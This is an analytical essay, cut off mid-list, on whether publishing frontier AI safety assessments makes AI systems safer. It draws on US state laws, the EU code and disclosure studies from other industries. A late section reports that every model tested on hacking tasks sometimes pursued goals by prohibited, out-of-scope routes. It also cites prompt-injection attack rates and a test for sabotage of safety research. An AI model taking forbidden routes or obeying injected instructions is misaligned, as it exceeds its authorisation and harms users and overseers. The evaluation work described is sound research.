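# Whether publishing frontier AI safety assessments would make AI systems safer

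## What developers and governments publish, and how publication is supposed to improve safety

Frontier AI usually refers to the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, train and release these models. Around each release, the companies carry out safety assessments, which are structured tests or reviews of a model's dangers, its safeguards or the company's safety practices. For example, a dangerous-capability test might check whether the model can help someone break into a computer network, and a safeguard test might check whether it still refuses to help when the user disguises the request.

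Developers, government institutes and independent evaluators publish part of what they find in safety assessments. Publication began as a voluntary practice and is becoming a legal duty in parts of the United States and in the European Union. Supporters of these duties expect publication to make AI systems safer. For that to happen, somebody has to read the findings and act on them, and the developer has to respond by changing the system, not only the report.

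### The documents and who controls them

The most familiar of these documents is the system card, also called a model card, which a developer writes about its own model and usually publishes on the day of release. It describes the tests the developer ran, the risks it found and the safeguards it added. OpenAI published one for GPT-5 in August 2025. The developer chooses the tests, the wording and the publication date, within limits that legislators have only recently begun to set.

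State bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation write government test reports. In September 2025 the US center published an evaluation of models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. It didn't need permission to test them because anyone can download them. But the UK institute needs a developer to give it access to a model kept on the developer's own servers, especially before release. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) describes one such arrangement, in which several companies promised to give the UK government early or priority access for safety research. The institute decides what to publish, but it also has to consider whether the developer will cooperate next time.

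Third-party reports come from evaluators outside both government and the developer. METR, a non-profit that tests what AI systems can do on their own, published one on GPT-5 in August 2025. Outsiders have more trouble telling who controls these reports than who controls the other kinds. An evaluator who works only with the public product can publish freely but sees little. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reports that evaluators who want non-public information usually get it through a custom contract whose terms the public rarely sees, and that the developer can then substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the work. Several of the paper's authors work at organisations that carry out such assessments, including METR, so they know these contracts at first hand but also have an interest in wider access.

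### What the law makes public

California acted first with SB 53, which took effect on January 1, 2026. The law covers models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations and places the heaviest duties on "large frontier developers", those with annual revenue above $500 million. The California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* requires every covered developer to post a transparency report before or when it deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model. The basic report contains little beyond the release date, languages, intended uses and restrictions on use. A large developer must add summaries of its catastrophic-risk assessments, their results, the extent to which third-party evaluators took part, and the other steps it took under its own safety framework. A system card that contains all the required information satisfies the reporting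 duty. Large developers must also publish the framework itself.

The word "catastrophic" narrows the duty considerably. The National Law Review's *California's SB 53* (2026) explains that the term covers a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. A test of whether a chatbot gives bad medical advice to one patient at a time would ordinarily fall outside it. The statute covers the assessments that the developer's own framework calls for, and does not prescribe particular tests or a pass mark. A developer that hired an outside evaluator must summarise how far that evaluator was involved, but need not publish what the evaluator wrote. The developer may also redact material to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, if it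 describes and justifies the redactions as far as those concerns allow and keeps the full text for five years.

Some information goes only to the state. Large developers send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, normally every three months. Developers also report critical safety incidents to the office, which is due to begin publishing anonymised annual summaries of these incidents by 2027. The public therefore learns more about a model on the market than about one a company uses only internally, even if the internal model is more capable.

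New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. The Governor signed its final amendments on March 27, 2026 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). In *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, the law firm Morrison Foerster describes the frameworks and transparency reports that New York and California require as identical. Under the New York State Senate's amending bill, *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), a new office within the Department of Financial Services receives the internal-use summaries, along with reports of critical safety incidents within 72 hours. The bill exempts both from the state's public-records law. From 2028 the office is to produce an annual report with anonymised, aggregated information about incidents. It may also consider further publication requirements, so more information could become public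 without a new statute.

Illinois went further with SB 315, which Governor J.B. Pritzker signed on July 6, 2026. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) identifies it as the first act in the country to mandate independent third-party audits of frontier developers. The transparency report follows the California pattern, except that the summaries must be machine-readable. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* also requires large developers to hire an auditor every year from January 1, 2028. Neither party may hold a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the outcome. The auditor sees unredacted material. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must post a high-level summary and a redacted copy. The copy it sends to the state agency and the attorney general is also redacted.

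The Illinois auditor examines whether a developer complies with the act's requirements on frameworks, reports and internal controls. The act requires developers to follow their own frameworks, so the audit can catch a company that promised a safeguard and never built it. But a company that follows a weak framework could still pass.

The European arrangement differs in what it gives the regulator and what it gives the public. Developers of the most advanced models have duties under the EU AI Act and can demonstrate compliance by signing a voluntary code. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories, while xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. That chapter, the Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), commits each signatory to give the Commission's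 AI Office a Model Report by the time the model reaches the market, with a delay of up to 15 business days in some cases. In the report, the developer justifies treating the model's risks as acceptable and explains how it chose its outside evaluators or why it used none. The AI Office receives the report without redactions, unless national security law requires them.

The European public gets much less. Signatories publish a summary of the report only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or mitigate systemic risks, the Code's term for the large-scale risks of the most advanced models. The summary describes results and safeguards at a high level, and the developer may remove sensitive commercial information. The developer need not publish a summary for a model that counts as "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier reference model. California makes publication the main duty and does not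 routinely require developers to send the state a fuller version of the release report. The European design is better if disclosure improves safety by helping a well-informed regulator act, while California's is better if it does so by prompting customers, journalists or rival experts to act.

### The action cycle

Legislators have said little about how publishing a summary would make a model safer. New York's amending bill opens with findings that transparency can advance "accountability, competition, and public trust", but it does not explain how. The best-known explanation comes from Archon Fung, Mary Graham and David Weil, three American public policy scholars who studied disclosure rules across many industries and described a process they call the action cycle.

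Publication is supposed to improve safety by changing users' decisions. An organisation discloses information about its product or conduct. Users notice the information, understand it and consider it in a decision they were already going to make, and some decide differently. The organisation notices the change in their behaviour and works out why. It then changes the product to win them back, and the next round of disclosure shows the change.

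New cars in the United States carry safety ratings on the window sticker. Suppose a couple with a baby are choosing between two family cars at about the same price, and they buy the one with the better crash rating. If enough other buyers do the same, the maker of the lower-rated car loses sales. Its dealers report that customers keep mentioning the ratings, and its engineers reinforce the doors on the next model, even though nobody ordered the company to do so. This works smoothly because the rating is on the car when people buy it and uses a scale that anybody can read.

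Mary Graham has since applied this experience to AI in *Disclosure Dilemmas*. She writes that standardised, comparable information is supposed to inform consumers' choices and lead companies to make safer products, but that any of these steps can fail. Companies may publish information that people cannot use or understand. Consumers may have no real alternative, or be too busy to switch to one. Even if they do switch, the company may lack the ability or interest to lower the risk.

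Graham also stresses that such systems take years or decades to work. US financial reporting began with the securities laws of 1933 and 1934, which at first left out railroads and banks and did not standardise the reports. It became stronger as investors came to rely on it, as accountants, auditors and rating agencies gained a stake in it, and as Congress tightened the rules in response to successive crises. Frontier AI changes faster. Under the EU Code, developers should update the Model Reports for their most capable models at least every six months, unless a model has changed little or its successor is about to arrive. A reader who needs a year to absorb a system card may be reacting to a model that its developer has already replaced.

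Kolt and colleagues apply a version of the same mechanism to frontier AI. They argue that a duty to report the results of safety evaluations could deter developers from sacrificing safety for speed, and that outside experts who can check developers' claims would put pressure on less cautious firms to invest more in safety. They support this forecast by analogy with aviation, healthcare and finance, but do not test it. Their proposal sends the information mainly to governments, to other developers that report in return, and to independent experts able to keep it secure, so their argument supports reporting to selected recipients more strongly than it supports publication.

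### The argument in five premises

Put as an argument about frontier AI, the case for publication rests on five premises:

1. The published result tracks how safe the system is.
2. Someone able to affect the developer sees the result and understands it in time.
3. That person's decision rewards better results.
4. The reward exceeds the cost of improving.
5. Improving is a cheaper way to the reward than selecting, rewording or withholding results.

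Suppose a bank wants an AI system that reads customers' emails and drafts replies, and two developers have published system cards for their models. The cards report that instructions hidden in an email took control of the first developer's model in 2% of tests and the second's in 9%.

The first premise fails if the two developers used different sets of attacks, so that the gap reflects the difficulty of the tests. This can happen even if both developers are honest. The second fails if the bank's purchasing staff never open the system card, or open it only after signing a three-year contract. Brundage and colleagues doubt both premises when outsiders have only public information. They argue that such information rarely reveals the exact conditions of a test or whether its conclusions generalise, and that many important details are confidential and take an expert to interpret.

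Even if the bank reads and understands the figures, it may still choose the second developer because its model is cheaper or writes better replies, in which case the third premise fails. Dangerous-capability tests add another difficulty, because some readers see skill at finding software flaws as a reason to buy a model rather than as a hazard.

The last two premises concern the developer's costs and benefits. Let *R* be what a better published figure is worth to the second developer, *C* the cost of making the model resistant enough to earn that figure, and *G* the cost of getting the same figure by other means, such as using an easier set of attacks, choosing more flattering wording or quietly dropping the test. *C* includes any delay to the release, and *G* includes the risk of exposure. The developer has a commercial reason to improve the model only when *C* is smaller than both *R* and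 *G*. If *G* is the smallest of the three, the developer improves the figure without improving the model. If *R* is the smallest, it publishes its 9% and changes neither.

All three state acts forbid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, which gives developers more reason not to lie outright. The acts exempt statements made reasonably and in good faith, and this exemption would often cover a developer that chose less demanding tests and described them openly.

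The argument works only if all five premises hold for the same result and the same reader. A regulator may understand a finding but have no power to act on it, while a large customer who has that power may never read it. But a single buyer with a large enough contract, or a single official who can delay a release, could be enough to satisfy the second and third premises.

### Improvement without readers

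Publication might also make systems safer without any outside reward, because a developer that must publish the results of its assessments first has to carry them out. Its staff have to choose the tests, record the results and put the company's name to them. In doing so, they may find a fault that nobody had looked for, and fix it because they would rather not ship a faulty model. Kolt and colleagues cite a similar view, that reporting builds a norm of noticing and admitting mistakes, although they have in mind reports that others will read and learn from.

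On this route, models would get safer even if the public ignored every system card. Repairs would also come before publication, whereas in the action cycle they follow a reader's reaction. Early repairs can be misread as evidence for this route, though, because a company may also fix a fault before release to avoid bad headlines. That repair belongs to the action cycle, since the company is responding to a penalty it expects. A repair belongs to this route only if the company would have made it without expecting an audience.

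If the benefit of this route comes from doing the assessment and writing it up, a confidential report to a regulator should produce most of it without publication, and might produce more, because staff could write frankly. The route also adds nothing where a developer would have run the same tests anyway, so the companies that already test most thoroughly have the least to gain. A reluctant company may do only the minimum needed to produce a report.

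### What counts as improvement

Improvement here means safer systems and safer practices. A developer improves when it strengthens a model's safeguards, holds back a model it cannot yet make safe, secures its unreleased models against theft, or gives its safety staff the power to stop a launch. Longer system cards, extra tables of results, and newly posted audit summaries are fuller disclosure. Fuller disclosure may lead to improvement, but whether it does is in dispute, so it cannot be taken as proof that safety has improved.

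Disclosure and safety are easy to confuse because disclosure is easier to observe. Anybody can count the pages of a system card or check whether it appeared on the day of release. Much of what the state laws require can be checked this way, and a developer could meet all its publication duties by publishing a candid account of a dangerous model on time. A better test score doesn't prove improvement either, unless the test stayed the same.

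The effect of publication on safety should also be judged against what the same developer would have released and done if it had not published its findings. Comparing a new model with an older one can mislead, because each new frontier model tends to be more capable than the last. A developer may add stronger safeguards and still release something more dangerous than it sold a year earlier. Nobody can directly observe what a developer would have done without publishing. The closest available evidence comes from cases in which a specific change followed a published finding, and from industries in which some firms had to publish while similar firms did not.

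## What publishing inspection results achieved in other industries

Governments in the United States set safety rules for restaurants, workplaces and water suppliers, and recorded violations, long before most people could see those records. When they began to publicise the records, researchers could measure the additional effect of publicity. In auditing, by contrast, Congress used publication mainly as a threat.

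### Restaurant hygiene grades in Los Angeles

In November 1997 a Los Angeles television station broadcast hidden-camera footage of dirty restaurant kitchens. Two months later the county began issuing a grade card after every hygiene inspection, with an A for a score of 90 to 100, a B for 80 to 89, a C for 70 to 79, and just the numerical score for anything lower. Inspectors had scored restaurants for years, but diners had no easy way to see the results. By the end of 1998, most restaurants were in cities that required them to display the card in the window.

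Jin and Leslie, in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (2003), matched inspection records for 13,544 restaurants with tax data on their revenue from 1996 to 1998. Inspectors arrived at random times, so restaurants still waiting for their first grade card could serve as a comparison group for the revenue figures. Compulsory display of the cards raised the average inspection score by 4.4 points, or 5.3%. Before the cards, a restaurant's revenue did not respond to changes in its score. Afterwards, revenue rose by 5.7% for restaurants with an A, or nearly $15,000 a year for the average restaurant. It rose by 0.7% for those with a B and fell by 1% for those with a C.

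The most important readers of a restaurant's hygiene grade were diners at the door, who could see it at a glance and go elsewhere. Later evidence from San Francisco also suggests that people use hygiene scores when they see them while choosing where to eat. *Digitizing Disclosure*, a conference paper, reports that showing the scores on the review site Yelp cut purchase intentions for low-scoring restaurants by 12% relative to other restaurants.

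Los Angeles restaurants that could choose whether to display the card improved almost as much, by 3.9%. Jin and Leslie warn that many of them may have expected display to become compulsory, so the figure is weak evidence of the effect of purely voluntary disclosure.

Inspectors may have marked more generously once a low grade could hurt a business, so higher scores do not prove that kitchens became cleaner. Jin and Leslie therefore used hospital records, and estimated that the grade cards cut hospitalisations for foodborne illness by 20%. They also found that diners switching to cleaner restaurants could not fully explain the drop.

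This became one of the best-known results in research on disclosure. *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader, 2019) counts nearly 30 jurisdictions that have since adopted restaurant grading, and calls the case the cornerstone of the work by Fung, Graham and Weil, who described the action cycle. Ho and colleagues had accepted the result until they planned a trial in Seattle and found that hospitalisations varied too much to detect even a 20% effect reliably.

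They then collected hospital data going back to 1983 and found that Southern California had suffered one of the largest salmonella outbreaks in the state's history. It peaked around 1994 and apparently came from contaminated eggs at a single large ranch. Jin and Leslie's hospital data began in 1995, so the end of the outbreak looked like an effect of the grade cards. In 1998, reported salmonella fell by 19.5% in Los Angeles County and by 40.8% in neighbouring Orange County, which did not grade restaurants.

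The statistical model added to the problem. The aim was to compare foodborne illness with other digestive disorders, in Los Angeles and elsewhere, before and after the cards:

*E* = (*F*<sub>LA</sub> − *F*<sub>C</sub>) − (*D*<sub>LA</sub> − *D*<sub>C</sub>)

After Los Angeles began grading restaurants on hygiene, hospitalisations for foodborne illness fell by about 17%, both there and in the rest of Southern California. Hospitalisations for other digestive disorders rose by about 8% in Los Angeles and 9% in the rest of the region. This comparison suggests that grading had almost no effect. Jin and Leslie's model gave a fall of about 24% from the same data because it allowed the comparison area only one trend for both kinds of illness. That trend was a fall of about 5%, the average of the two, so both the fall in foodborne illness and the rise in other disorders in Los Angeles looked exceptional.

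Some of the original result remains in a corrected model. Compared with the whole of California, using the original years and list of diseases, hospitalisations still fell by about 18% where display was compulsory. The effect becomes smaller and statistically insignificant when Ho and colleagues add campylobacter, one of the two leading causes of bacterial foodborne illness. In their reply, Jin and Leslie (2019) maintain that the decline is pronounced compared with central and northern California, but accept that it is insignificant compared with the rest of Southern California.

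Southern California is the fairer comparison because it went through the same outbreak. The comparison could understate any benefit if the Los Angeles cards also affected restaurants in neighbouring counties, but Ho and colleagues looked for such spillovers and found no significant ones. Their estimates are imprecise, so the cards may still have prevented some illness.

Ho and colleagues did not re-examine the findings on scores and revenue. The available evidence suggests that customers rewarded better grades, and scores rose. But the main evidence that higher scores meant cleaner kitchens came from the hospital records, and it is now weak.

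### Press releases about dangerous workplaces

In 2009 the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal workplace-safety regulator, began issuing press releases about employers that broke its rules. According to "Regulation by Shaming" (2020), an article in the trade magazine *Safety+Health*, OSHA sent a release to local media and trade publications for any fine of at least $40,000. Unlike the restaurant cards, the releases covered only bad performers.

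A factory fined $41,000 is probably much like one fined $39,000, but only the larger fine led to a press release, so the cutoff created a natural experiment. Johnson (2020), in *Regulation by Shaming*, used it to study how publicity about one workplace affected others, and found that the others complied substantially better and had fewer injuries. OSHA would have needed 210 additional inspections to improve compliance as much as a single press release did. JLC's *Study*, a trade-press summary of the research, puts the improvement in compliance at 73%.

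Johnson's evidence suggests that employers were trying to avoid costly responses from their workers. For example, staff who read about a serious accident risk at a nearby plant might ask about their own machines, and some might leave if they disliked the answer. Employers improved in anticipation, so workers did not have to do this at every plant. The effect depends on workers hearing the news and having some bargaining power, so declining unions and struggling local newspapers might weaken it, according to a research summary from the American Economic Association.

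This is the strongest evidence from the four industries that publicity can reduce harm, because injuries fell as well as violations. The releases were also unusually authoritative, because OSHA had already inspected the workplace and issued a fine.

### Drinking-water reports

A 1996 law made American community water suppliers report to their customers every year on the contaminants they had detected and the legal limits they had broken. Suppliers serving at least 10,000 people had to mail the report to every household. Smaller ones could use a less direct method, such as printing it in a local newspaper.

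In *The impacts of the "right to know"* (2008), Lori Bennear and Sheila Olmstead studied 517 drinking water suppliers in Massachusetts from 1990 to 2003. Those that had to mail the report to customers reduced their total violations by 30% to 44%. Serious health violations fell by more, 40% to 57%, according to Bennear and Olmstead's *Information Disclosure and Drinking Water Quality*. Before the reports began, a large supplier broke the rules about once every two years.

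It is less clear whose decision mattered. Households cannot change their water supplier without moving to another town, and bottled water replaces so little of their water use that the supplier would hardly notice. Bennear and Olmstead suspected that suppliers feared a political reaction. They doubted that suppliers had learned anything from compiling the reports, since they already had to monitor their water and tell the state about violations.

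Baker, Bennear and Olmstead (2022), in *Does Information Disclosure Reduce Drinking Water Violations in the United States?*, extended the work to the whole country. They matched water suppliers that had similar characteristics and past violations but different disclosure duties, and compared how their violations changed between 1990 and 2001. Disclosure reduced health-based violations by about 33%, and the improvement lasted at least four years. How suppliers delivered the information mattered less than whether they disclosed it.

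The national data also weakened the political explanation, which was that suppliers responded because they feared angry voters. In that case, they might have responded more where customers were richer or had particular political loyalties, but Baker and colleagues found no such differences. The researchers now think it more likely that suppliers learned from measuring and reporting their own performance, although they could not test this directly.

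The earlier objection still has some force, because suppliers already had the information. Violations nevertheless fell after suppliers began reporting to the public as well as to the state. Reporting to the state alone had not produced the same result. Perhaps managers paid more attention to the information once they had to show it to customers.

Suppliers also take their own water samples. Earlier research found that some sampled strategically to avoid detecting violations, and Baker and colleagues could not check for this nationwide without paper records from more than 46,000 systems. Suppliers can also kill more bacteria by adding disinfectant, but this creates by-products that may cause cancer. Within the limits of their data, Baker and colleagues found no sign that suppliers had replaced bacterial violations with by-product violations.

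### Audit firms and the threat of publication

Investors rely on audit firms to check companies' accounts. After a series of accounting scandals, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to check the audit firms themselves. Its staff inspect the firms and write a report on each one. The public can read about faults the inspectors found in particular audits. Criticism of a firm's quality control, meaning the way it trains, supervises and checks its own auditors, is confidential at first. The firm has twelve months to fix the problem to the board's satisfaction, and the board publishes the criticism only if the firm fails to do so.

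The firm therefore has a reason to improve before outsiders read anything. It also gains little from better wording or an easier test, because the board decides whether the repair is good enough. In terms of the five premises, the rule raises *G*, the difficulty of looking better without improving.

The threat of publication depends on its readers, first the board's staff and then the directors who choose a company's auditor. A firm has less to fear if those directors would ignore what is published. The published reports can't be used to measure how well the rule works, because they leave out any fault that the firm repairs in time. A firm might also satisfy the inspectors with new procedures that do little for its audits. Legislators could copy the rule for AI, but the case for doing so rests on the rule's design, which is weaker evidence than a measured effect on injuries or violations.

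### What the successes shared

The measured improvements in restaurants, workplaces and water supply all came from adding publicity to existing rules and penalties. Los Angeles could close a restaurant that scored below 60 twice in a row, OSHA had already fined the employers it named, and water suppliers faced legal limits on dozens of contaminants. Bennear and Olmstead conclude that disclosure complements such regulation, but leave open whether disclosure could replace it.

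Five other conditions made publication more likely to work. A short result takes little time to read. Readers who have a real alternative can act on the result. If they make the same decision repeatedly, the inspected organization has a reason to improve before the next one. An inspector whom the organization did not choose has less reason to be lenient. If the measure is closely tied to the harm, a better result is more likely to mean a safer product.

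| Condition | Restaurants | Workplaces | Drinking water | Audit firms | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short result | Yes: a letter in the window | Yes: a press release about one employer | Partly: a longer report that lists violations | Partly: a detailed report, but publication is itself a warning | Seldom: many test results and no common grade |
| Reader with a real alternative | Yes: another restaurant | Partly: workers can complain or leave | No: one supplier per area | Partly: companies can change auditor, but large ones have few to choose from | Partly: customers can choose another developer, but bystanders cannot |
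| Repeated decision | Yes: every meal out | Yes: workers keep deciding whether to stay | No: households rarely choose a supplier | Yes: companies reappoint or replace their auditor | Partly: contracts come up for renewal, but the model may change first |
| Inspector the inspected party did not choose | Yes: the county | Yes: OSHA | No: suppliers take their own samples | Yes: the PCAOB | Seldom: developers run most tests and control much of the access |
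| Measure tied to the harm | Disputed: scores rose, but the effect on illness is uncertain | Yes: violations and injuries both fell | Mostly: legal limits on harmful contaminants | Partly: poor quality control makes bad audits more likely | Uncertain: tests stand in for rare or unprecedented harms |
| Existing rules and penalties | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Limited: duties to publish and follow a framework, usually without a pass mark |

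Frontier AI doesn't fully meet any of these conditions, which is a reason to expect smaller effects, but publication could still work. Water suppliers improved even though their customers had no alternative, made no regular choice and relied on the suppliers' own samples.

Four cases are also a small sample, and researchers know them well partly because they appeared to work. Ho and colleagues cite less encouraging results elsewhere. Report cards on nursing homes led patients to better homes, but the effect was minimal. Report cards on heart surgery made society worse off on balance because of how hospitals selected patients.

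People who read restaurant hygiene or workplace safety results have a personal reason to care, because bad hygiene can make them ill and an unguarded machine can injure them. The state AI laws, by contrast, focus on catastrophes whose victims may never have used the model. A bank might carefully compare two developers on whether an attacker could hijack its email assistant, but ignore whether either model could help someone attack a power grid. Publication therefore has a better chance of reducing harms to customers than harms to other people.

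The measures also differ in stability. In July 1997, before the grade cards, Los Angeles changed how inspectors calculated hygiene scores. The average score rose by about 8 points, though Jin and Leslie presume that the kitchens had not changed. This increase was almost twice the effect they attributed to the cards, and they could separate the two only because they knew the date of each change. A developer that revises its tests between models can produce a similar jump in scores.

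Studies of frontier AI would also have only a few developers to compare, whereas Jin and Leslie studied thousands of restaurants and Baker and colleagues studied tens of thousands of water systems. The AI developers also differ in many ways besides how much they publish. Even if publication has an effect, researchers are therefore unlikely to estimate it as reliably as the effect of OSHA's press releases.

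### What researchers have said about AI disclosure

In a 2023 essay, written after seven leading AI companies had promised the White House more transparency, Mary Graham warned against expecting quick results. The restaurant cards did seem to work quickly, since Jin and Leslie found that scores had reached their new level by the second quarter of 1998. But Los Angeles already had inspectors, a scoring system and years of practice, and needed only to have the results posted in restaurant windows. AI developers and governments are still working out what to measure.

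Graham also points out that disclosure rules are political compromises, which companies can shape to serve their own interests. They can create new inequalities if only some people can use the information. For example, a bank with its own testing team could learn a good deal from a system card, while a small school choosing a homework assistant might learn nothing. She recommends that regulators monitor whether disclosure works, update the rules often and enforce them against evasion.

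Graham judges disclosure systems mainly by whether public information improves in scope, accuracy and use over time. The Illinois audit requirement would count as progress in scope. Her test is sensible for a system's early years, but a system could pass it without making any model safer.

Graham's essay mentions a proposal from US senators for a "nutritional label" for AI systems. Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy*, examine what labels of this kind can achieve for training data, the text and other material from which a model learns. Daniel Ho, who led the reanalysis of the restaurant grades, is one of the authors. They argue that policymakers commit three fallacies, each of which overlooks a gap:

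- The specification gap lies between the goal of a rule and the information it makes companies disclose. California's AB 2013 requires developers of generative AI to state whether their training data contains personal information. A woman who wants to know whether a developer used her own blog would need a way to search the data.
- The enforcement gap lies between what the law requires on paper and what anyone does to make sure that companies comply.
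- The impact gap lies between disclosing information and changing what developers do or what the public understands.

Rules for publishing AI safety results can also leave their purpose unspecified. California requires risk summaries but does not name the decision they should inform. A short summary is unlikely to serve either customers or regulators well. A customer comparing two models needs results from the same test, while a regulator deciding whether to delay a release needs the failures, the test conditions and the exact version of the model.

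The impact gap also applies to AI safety assessments, because a developer can publish a safety finding, like a data summary, and then change nothing. The restaurant, workplace and water studies show that publication can narrow this gap when some people read the results or are expected to, but not that it does so automatically.

The enforcement gap applies only partly to AI safety assessments. Shen and colleagues explain that nobody can tell by questioning a finished model whether people consented to the use of their data. A model can also memorise a text without repeating it. Safety results are often easier to check. If a developer claims that its chatbot refuses 99% of requests for help with a cyberattack, an outside researcher can send it similar requests and count the refusals. But the researcher cannot do this with a model that the company uses only internally, or with a test version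 whose safeguards the developer has removed.

Even where outsiders can repeat a test, they cannot easily tell what the developer left out. Shen and colleagues describe the same difficulty with training data. An outsider may be able to confirm that a developer used the data it disclosed, but finding undisclosed data is much harder, because the outsider has to know what to look for. Similarly, repeating a published safety test may confirm its result without revealing a worse result on another test.

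Safety results also go out of date faster than descriptions of training data. The data used for a particular version of a model is fixed once training ends, so an accurate description of it stays accurate. But the same version may become safer or more dangerous when its developer adjusts a safeguard or connects it to new tools.

Shen and colleagues see two ways to close the specification gap for training data. Governments could require more disclosure, or researchers could develop technical methods of verifying a claim while revealing less. More disclosure is particularly risky for safety results, because an attacker could learn working methods from a full account of a dangerous-capability test, and a developer could train its next model on the published questions. For the most dangerous tests, verification or confidential access for a few qualified readers is therefore better than publishing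 everything.

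## What a published result shows about safety

The first premise is that a published result reflects how safe the system is. A system card contains dozens of results, which measure things as different as a model's skill at hacking and its resistance to a fraudulent email. Whether a result is evidence of safety depends on what the tester measured and how.

### Capability, safeguards and behaviour

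Dangerous-capability tests measure what a model can do, and safeguard tests measure how well its protections work. Behaviour tests, often called propensity tests, measure what the model tends to do when nobody is trying to make it misbehave.

For a bank that wants an AI system to answer customers' emails, the capability question is whether the model could break into the bank's network. The safeguard question is whether a criminal's email could make it do so. The behaviour question is whether it would do so unprompted, perhaps because a file it needed was locked.

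On a safeguard or behaviour test, it is usually clear which result is better. Gray Swan, a company that attacks AI systems to test them, tried to redirect OpenAI's models with hidden instructions, as a criminal might do to the bank's email assistant. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), an attacker allowed 15 attempts would succeed about 8.5% of the time against GPT-6 Astra and 27.0% of the time against the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. The lower rate is better for the bank's honest customers. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues tested whether four models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants, and found no confirmed case.

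A capability result can count for or against an AI system, depending on who reads it. In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published results from Zero Energy, a simulated company network that it had built to resist attack. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra took control of the network's research systems in every run they completed, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre treated this as a warning and urged organisations to revisit their risk assessments. A security firm that wants an AI system to find holes in its clients' networks might see the same result as a reason to use one of the two successful models.

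Other scores for these models have the same double meaning. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* found a sharp increase in the model's ability to attack current, off-the-shelf software and hardware. OpenAI cited a perfect score on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks, as an example of how far the model had advanced. A developer could lower such scores by making its model worse at programming, but it would lose customers, so it is more likely to keep the ability and add safeguards. A capability result is therefore more useful for judging how strong those safeguards need to be than for measuring safety.

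A low capability score may also mean only that the test was weak. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run on Zero Energy took 5 hours and 18 minutes, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. A tester who stopped every run after five hours would have recorded no successes, and might have concluded that the model posed little danger to a well-defended company. AISI has found more generally that measured capability changes when testers let a model use more computing power. It presents its Zero Energy results as the least these models can do.

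Tests can overstate danger too. Zero Energy had no human defenders, AISI had turned off some standard Windows protections, and a misconfigured router gave the models an easier start than AISI intended. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) reports that every model AISI tested on hacking tasks tried at least sometimes to reach the goal by a prohibited or out-of-scope route. A tester who misses this cheating may credit the model with a skill it did not use. A model may also have seen the answers in its training data. OpenAI worried about this with ExploitBench, so it built a second version from 20 more recent flaws. GPT-6 Astra still did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol on that version.

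### Results before and after safeguards

Test results on a model's capabilities and its safeguards are much more useful together than apart. *Mind the Mitigation Gap* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) argues that developers should run and publish both "pre-mitigation" tests, which measure what a model can do before anyone adds protections, and "post-mitigation" tests, which measure whether the protections work.

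Suppose a model refuses 99% of dangerous requests. The other 1% hardly matters if the model knows little about weapons, but if it knows a great deal, a determined attacker might need only one answer. A weak model can also look safe despite poor safeguards, and its developer may then put the same safeguards on a much stronger successor.

Bowen and colleagues illustrated this with four models that were then current. They first asked questions about potentially dangerous chemistry that were mild enough not to trigger the models' filters. OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4o answered 70% to 75% correctly, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet 55%, and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro 45%. The researchers then rewrote the questions as requests that someone trying to build a chemical weapon might make. GPT-4o complied with half of them, and each of the other models with fewer than 15%. GPT-4o and o1 looked equally worrying on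 knowledge alone, while o1 looked much like the two less knowledgeable models on refusals alone. Both results were needed to show that GPT-4o was the one model that was both knowledgeable and compliant.

The exercise demonstrates a method but does not measure the risk. The researchers had no access to models without safeguards, so they used mild questions as a stand-in. Their cutoffs for high knowledge and high compliance were also arbitrary.

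They found that most developers published results from only before or only after safety mitigations. OpenAI's report on o1 gave both. Anthropic tested the capabilities of "low-refusal" versions of its models, without clearly defining the term, and published no post-mitigation results. Google's report on Gemini 1.5 covered only the model with its protections in place. The Chinese developer DeepSeek reported no safety tests for its R1 model. These documents are now old, but the reporting problem persists, partly because "before" and "after" are less distinct than they sound.

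Developers train a model to refuse harmful requests, then usually add classifiers, which are separate programs that detect and block harmful use. OpenAI ran its main tests of GPT-6 Astra's resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get past a model's refusals, without these outer protections. The results show how well the refusal training works by itself. A reader who took them for the failure rate of the product customers use would overestimate the danger, and one who took them for a test of the model without refusal training would underestimate it.

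### What readers need to know about a test

Two proposals from 2025 set out the details that a reader needs in order to judge a result. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, wrote a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological capabilities, after consulting 23 experts from governments, companies, universities and civil society. The standard has six groups of questions:

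- What danger is the test about, and what score would show that a model has the ability in question or lacks it?
- How many questions does the test contain, what kind are they, and who or what graded the answers?
- Exactly which version of the model did the testers use, which safeguards were on, and how did they try to draw out its best performance?
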